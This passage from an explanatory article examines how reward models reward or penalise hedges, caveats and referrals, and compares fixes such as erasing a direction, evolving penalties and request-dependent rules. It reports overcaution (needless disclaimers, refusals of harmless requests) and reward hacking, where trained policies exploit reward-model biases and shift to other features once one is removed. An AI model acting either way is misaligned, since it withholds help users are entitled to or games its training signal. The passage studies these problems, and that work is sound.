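None of the edits targets caveats, although removing template-like phrases may delete some stock closing lines. If a developer added "delete the caveat" to the list, pairs won by a boilerplate referral would lose influence, but so would pairs won by the ibuprofen warning, because their margin would also collapse when the warning disappeared. For chat and safety answers, the method's safeguard is that an edited version must share at least 55% of its words with the original. An editor could cut a 15-word warning from a 100-word answer and easily meet that requirement. The rules for programming answers require the editor to keep warnings when trimming comments, but the chat rules have no such exception and would need one.

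### Erasing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues repaired the penalty on hedges without any retraining. They recorded each reward model's internal state at the end of an answer, a long list of numbers $h$, for several hundred answers with and without the hedge. The average difference between the two versions, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that stands for hedging. For every new answer they then removed the part of $h$ that lies along this direction:

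$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The final layer scores $h'$ instead of $h$. If that layer is a weighted sum, two answers whose internal states differ only along $p$ get the same score, whatever the prompt.

Before the repair, adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The table gives more detail for Skywork-V2-8B, where "Knew" means the model had ranked the correct answer above the wrong one when both were direct.

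| Comparison | Best result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | High | 0.7% | 60.2% |
| Maths: hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | High | 26.5% | 68.1% |
| Maths: direct correct answer beats hedged correct answer, model knew | High | 100% | 59.9% |
| Maths: the same, model didn't know | Low | 100% | 50.8% |
| PlausibleQA: direct correct answer beats hedged correct answer, model knew | High | 98.8% | 74.3% |
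| PlausibleQA: the same, model didn't know | Low | 87.2% | 23.1% |

On PlausibleQA, the repaired model scores answers much as a developer would want. It prefers the direct answer when the answer is within its knowledge and the hedged one when it isn't, an ability that the blanket penalty had apparently been partly hiding. The repair is cruder on maths. Even when the answer was within the model's knowledge, it scored the hedged version of a correct answer higher about 40% of the time, which would encourage needless doubt.

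The five models averaged 70.1% accuracy on RewardBench 2 both before and after the repair. The repair also had some effect outside the question sets used to find the direction. In 257 RewardBench 2 comparisons where it changed the winner, GPT-5.1 rated the new winners as more uncertain (3.29 out of 10, against 2.40 for the old winners). One drawback was that the average gap between good and bad responses in one Skywork model shrank from 20.2 points to 5.2. If the developer left the drift penalty unchanged, it would hold the policy nearly four times as tightly to its starting point.

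An experiment on agreement with the user gives reason to doubt that the same approach would work for referrals. Agreeing is good only when the user is right, just as a referral is useful only in some cases. Fein and colleagues found a direction for agreement and erased it, then tested AllenAI's model on the BigBench questions. Harmful agreement, where the model endorsed a user's wrong suggestion when it would otherwise have been right, barely fell, from 55.4% to 52.4%. Useful agreement, where it endorsed a correct suggestion when it would otherwise have been wrong, fell from 78.0% to 19.6%.

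Erasing a direction for "contains a referral" would probably lower the scores of necessary referrals in the same way. A partial erasure might do less damage. In tests of stated confidence levels, removing half of the relevant direction raised the correlation between confidence and correctness in AllenAI's model from 0.27 to 0.33, while removing all of it cut the correlation to 0.10. A developer could also build the direction only from harmless questions with pointless caveats, in the hope that the model represents whether a caveat is relevant separately from whether one is present. Nobody seems to have tried this.

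### Penalties found during training

Retraining and erasing both require the developer to know the bias in advance. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for biases while the policy trains. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses and their reward scores. It looks for recurring flaws in the higher-scoring ones and can write one new penalty, such as a rule against asking several questions at once. A smaller model checks every response against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the response's score by half a point. The method drops a penalty when the sampled responses stop triggering it.

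They tested this on a counselling chatbot whose reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgments. With the reward model alone, the policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated counselling rated from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training. With the penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. A stock phrase also spread in the unpenalised run, where the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

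Did the system find any penalties for caveats? Across four runs, three for counselling and one for story writing, it wrote 63 distinct penalties. Three of them concern hedging:

- "Hedged disclaimer before observation", for openings like "tell me if this misses the mark". This one is a hedge in the sense used here, despite its name.
- "Hedged or qualified question phrasing", for questions wrapped in softening clauses.
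- "Over-qualified hedging on simple asks", from a run with longer conversations.

None concerns a referral, an AI disclaimer or a safety warning. This is only weak evidence that the reward model doesn't score them higher, because the chatbot was playing the counsellor and had little reason to send people elsewhere. The instructions also told the penalty writer not to penalise anything that might be genuine quality, and it may have judged that referrals were.

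The hedging penalties suggest that this reward model gave higher scores to some tentative replies, unlike the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested on factual questions. Psychologists may well want a counsellor who is interpreting someone's feelings to add "tell me if I'm wrong", in which case the system was penalising a caveat that experts wanted. The final policy still scored higher than the unpenalised one for ethical and professional conduct (4.32 against 3.98), though the raters for that measure were also language models.

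To use this method on caveats, a developer would have to word the penalty to apply only to unnecessary caveats and choose its size carefully. If a reward model adds 1.4 points for a boilerplate referral, a policy with a half-point penalty still gains 0.9 points by including it.

### When the bias moves elsewhere

Baldo and colleagues also tried the more obvious fix of training a new reward model on more data. To the roughly 30,000 original pairs, they added about 15,000 in which a response without the listed bad habits beat one that showed them. Accuracy on unseen comparisons hardly changed (78.6% against 78.5%). The policy trained on the new model again improved and then got worse while its reward kept rising, and most of its bad habits were different from before.

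Features that raise the score tend to occur together, so when a developer removes one of them, the policy turns to the others. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their example, a length penalty made a policy more confident and less accurate. They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful repair from one that only moved the bias, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. This is because the outcome depends on the responses the policy produces after the repair, which the fixed set doesn't contain.

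One published correction for length bias reduced the average correlation between score and length, pooled over a whole test set, from 0.316 to 0.037. A later re-examination found that, among answers to the same prompt, four leading reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the new bias was stronger than the original. The same study surveyed 30 published repairs, none of which reported enough evidence to rule out replacing one bias with another.

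They recommend training or selecting responses with the repaired reward model, using at least two different starting policies, and measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as the targeted feature. For caveats, confidence seems the most important of these to measure. If a developer removed the bonus for referrals from a reward model that still penalizes hedges, the policy would lose its incentive to send people to a doctor but keep its incentive to sound certain.

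### Rules that depend on the request

Explicit rules can do what a flat correction can't, because they can take the request into account. Mu and colleagues built such a system at OpenAI in 2024. They sorted requests into those the chatbot should refuse firmly, those it should decline with empathy (for example, when someone asks about methods of self-harm), and those it should simply answer. Each type had its own ranking of responses. A language model judged about 20 simple features of each response, such as whether it apologised or criticised the user. The researchers then fitted a weight to each feature and added the weighted sum to the ordinary reward:

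$$\text{total} = r(x, y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x, y)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the judged probability that response $y$ has feature $i$. The weights depend on the type of request, so "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" raises the score on a request for malware and lowers it on a request to summarise a news story about malware. This is the $v z$ term in the target formula, applied to refusals.

The researchers compared this with ordinary training on human safety comparisons. People who knew the policy well judged the results.

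| Training | Responses free of disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Plus human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| Plus rule-based scores | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The F1 score, a combined measure, was 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human comparisons. The rules needed only 518 human-labelled responses, mainly to tune the questions put to the judging model. But they also needed a strong judge, since the largest model classified the features correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest only 43.8%. The experiment is good evidence that rules can vary with the request, but it measured refusals, so it doesn't show that they would handle caveats equally well.

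A rule for caveats can check only whether one is present, as *AILuminate* does, or whether it fits the case, as *WildSEEK* does. Judging fit is harder, and the judge will make mistakes, but random mistakes are tolerable. Suppose a rule adds a point for a needed warning and subtracts one for a needless warning, and the judge tells them apart correctly 80% of the time. On average, a needed warning earns 0.6 points and a needless one loses 0.6. A rule that checks only for presence gives both a full point, even with a perfect judge. Consistent mistakes are worse, because a judge that treats every question about children as dangerous will train the policy to do the same.

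*DistressBench* (2026) includes criteria that openly reward disclaimers. The median pass rate on them was 8.3%, and dropping them raised overall scores by only 0.002 to 0.039, so they hardly affect the ranking of today's chatbots. But if a developer trained on these criteria, they would offer some of the easiest points available, because a model that almost always fails them could start passing by adding a line. *MIRA* (2026) instead counts excessive disclaimers as a fault. Training on it would discourage boilerplate, but if it were the only source of reward, nothing would encourage the model to keep warnings that users need.

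### What developers' published guidelines ask for

In the 2025 text of its Model Spec, a public description of intended model behaviour, OpenAI says the assistant should avoid excessive hedging, needless disclaimers and repeated reminders that it is an AI. On medical, legal and financial questions, the assistant should keep any disclaimer short and suggest a professional where appropriate.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, lists needless caveats and unrequested moralising among the familiar failures of over-caution. It also lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. This rule is very close to the four-cell target, since it makes the referral optional only in the low-risk case.

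A developer could turn either document into rules like those of Mu and colleagues, but whoever applies the rules would still have the hard task of deciding how to interpret words like "needless" and "where appropriate."

### How removal can go too far

The best objection to removing caveats is that people already trust medical answers from chatbots too much. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 300 people read medical answers written by doctors or by a language model and could hardly tell the two apart. They rated even the model's inaccurate answers as trustworthy, and many said they would follow them. Readers who can't recognise a bad answer need some other protection, and a referral to a doctor might provide it even if it appears under every answer.

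This argument is reasonable, so boilerplate isn't always worthless, but it also sends some readers to a doctor unnecessarily. As an invented example, suppose 2% of a chatbot's health answers are dangerously wrong, and 5% of readers act on a referral when they see one. If the referral appears under every answer, then for every 1,000 readers it protects one from a bad answer and sends 49 others to a doctor for nothing. If the chatbot instead attaches the referral to only 20% of its answers, and those include 80% of the wrong ones, it protects 0.8 readers per 1,000 and sends about 9 to a doctor for nothing. This keeps most of the protection with about a fifth as many needless visits, and readers might well pay more attention to a referral they see less often. But if the chatbot can't tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, selective referrals lose this advantage, and putting the referral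 under every answer may be better for high-risk subjects.

Standard checks on a repaired reward model could easily miss the loss of useful warnings. Fein and colleagues accepted a repair if accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than 5 percentage points. If a warning decided the right answer in 3% of a benchmark's comparisons, a repair that got all of those wrong and changed nothing else would lower accuracy by at most 3 points and could still pass. A developer who removes a caveat bonus therefore needs a separate set of risky questions, with warnings that doctors or other experts have judged necessary. The developer should reject any repair that lowers the scores of answers with those warnings relative to the same answers without them.
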